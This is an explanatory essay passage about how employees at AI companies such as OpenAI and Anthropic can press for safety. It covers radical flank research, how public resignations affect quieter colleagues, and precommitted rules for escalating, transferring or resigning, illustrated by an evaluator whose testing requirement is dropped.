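The order of events alone can't show whether staff pressure changed the decision in any of these cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that incidents and politics gave OpenAI a 70% chance of supporting the bills, and staff pressure raised it to 85%. If the company then supports them, there is only about an 18% chance (0.15/0.85) that it would not have done so without the pressure. Pressure can therefore be worthwhile without being the most likely reason for a particular decision. Dated internal drafts from before and after the criticism would be much better evidence than anyone's memory.

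The link between criticism and a company's decision is clearer when the company changes exactly what critics attacked. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from passing many AI safety laws. After heavy criticism, it said it would rewrite that part, according to Wiblin. But he thought the company's response still left states without any power to halt a dangerous model. Public criticism may therefore have led to a revision that left the most important problem unresolved.

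Wiblin uses cases like this to argue that more employees should object loudly, and that some should quit and speak in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, and he attributes this to the many people in the companies who want to do the right thing and to the companies' fear of losing staff. But his examples are mostly campaigns that people noticed, so they don't show how often it fails.

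### Whether open dissent helps quiet advocates

Sociologists use the term radical flank effect for the way a movement's more radical members change how others treat its moderates. The effect can help or hurt the moderates. Herbert Haines found in a 1984 study that outside funding for moderate American civil-rights organisations rose as more radical groups became prominent.

Later research found something similar in public opinion. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when the same movement contained a group that used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical goals alone did not have this effect. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate protest group, blocked a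 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

The effect does not always help. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) found that armed groups did not, on average, make mass nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed, and tended to reduce participation in them.

None of these studies concerns employees, and a company differs from a social movement. The public can easily tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, but a head of product may not distinguish a colleague who has just resigned on social media from the rest of the safety team, half of whom share a chat group with that colleague. The head of product also controls the team's assignments and may worry that the next private conversation will become public. If a leak investigation follows, even people who never spoke to a journalist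 may have to explain their messages.

On the other hand, a public resignation shows how much the company depends on its staff. Curi quotes an OpenAI investor who thinks chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. An executive who fears more departures may be glad to approve a modest request from someone who wants to stay. Open dissent also shows colleagues that others share their worries, so questions that once seemed eccentric become easier to ask in meetings.

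Open dissent probably helps a quiet advocate most when the advocate is clearly separate from the dissenter, their concerns are related, and the company wants to keep both kinds of employee. It is more likely to bring the advocate under suspicion if the dissenter appears to have used confidential information or managers think the two are working together. After a colleague's public resignation, an evaluator should make the request she would have made anyway and let the head of product draw his own conclusions. If she says more people will leave unless he agrees, she turns the request into a threat and may have to prove she can carry it out.

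She can check her own record for the effect of the resignation. If managers used to answer her requests within about a week and now take a month, or if they stop sending her early drafts, her position has probably worsened. If they start asking for her opinion before they set the launch date, it has probably improved. She should allow for anything else that changed that month, such as a serious incident or a new manager.

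### Rules for stopping

An employee who waits until a crisis to decide when to stop relying on quiet influence can usually find a reason to wait longer. The next launch might go better, a new executive might be sympathetic, or her shares might be about to vest. She can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance which events will make her act and what she will do.

| Event | First step | If that fails |
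|---|---|---|
| The company breaks a written safety commitment, for example by shipping a model that failed its test without a signed exception | Report it formally to the review group or the board's safety committee | Resign, and consider a report to the regulator |
| A manager blocks a report or removes a serious finding from it | Send the original through another approved channel | Transfer if the manager is the problem, or resign if senior leaders support him |
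| Managers refuse five serious requests in a row without giving adequate reasons | Ask a senior executive for a written explanation | Stop relying on persuasion, and move to a job that is useful without it |
| The company is about to cause severe harm, and neither its leaders nor the authorities act | Get independent legal advice at once | Speak publicly, without revealing secrets that the public doesn't need |

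These rules are suggestions, not findings, and an employee should adjust them to her company and to the harm she fears. She doesn't have to follow the steps in order if the danger is immediate, and nothing here should delay a report that the law or company policy requires.

The number of refusals is the most arbitrary part, but a rough calculation helps. Suppose a responsive company would grant 40% of her serious requests and an unresponsive one would grant 5%. If she starts out thinking both are equally likely, the chance that her company is unresponsive rises to about 80% after three refusals in a row and about 91% after five. This assumes her requests were sound and each decision was independent. If all five went to the same overworked manager, she has learned mostly about him, and a transfer may be enough.

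Staff can stop relying on influence without leaving the company. An engineer who protects model weights from theft may reduce the danger however badly the company behaves, so she could stop trying to change its strategy and keep doing that job. 80,000 Hours gives securing powerful systems as an example of work that is probably beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is. Someone whose main task is to write reassuring safety reports has much less reason to stay once executives ignore their findings.

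Resignation is hard to undo and she can usually use it only once, so she should decide beforehand whether she would resign silently or publicly. Most people who resign should expect far less attention than Coxon, whose posts drew 169 million views by paddo's count, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's widely reported resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A public statement is more useful if it describes a specific decision that others can check, and she should consult a lawyer before writing it.

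She should also arrange her life so that she can follow the rule. Savings that cover several months of expenses make it easier to resign, and so do friends outside the company. One of those friends can hold her to the rule without learning anything confidential. For the 400-run requirement, she might write this for herself:

> If the company removes the requirement without giving a good safety reason in writing, I will ask the review group within a week to restore it. If the next model ships without the requirement or an equally strict replacement, I will go to the board's safety committee. If the committee hasn't acted within 30 days, I will start looking for another job and leave within six months. I can change this rule only before the requirement is removed.

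The friend needs to know only that she has a rule with three steps and which step she has reached.

In the half-year described above, the head of product makes the requirement optional in May. The evaluator asks the review group to restore it, but the group says the launch schedule is too tight, which is not a safety reason. The next model ships in July without the requirement, and the board's committee promises to consider the matter in the autumn. By then her 30 days have passed. She has one more block of shares vesting in eight months, and she will probably find the committee's promise more convincing than she would have in January. Her rule gives her six months, so her friend should ask whether anything other than the value of the shares has changed.
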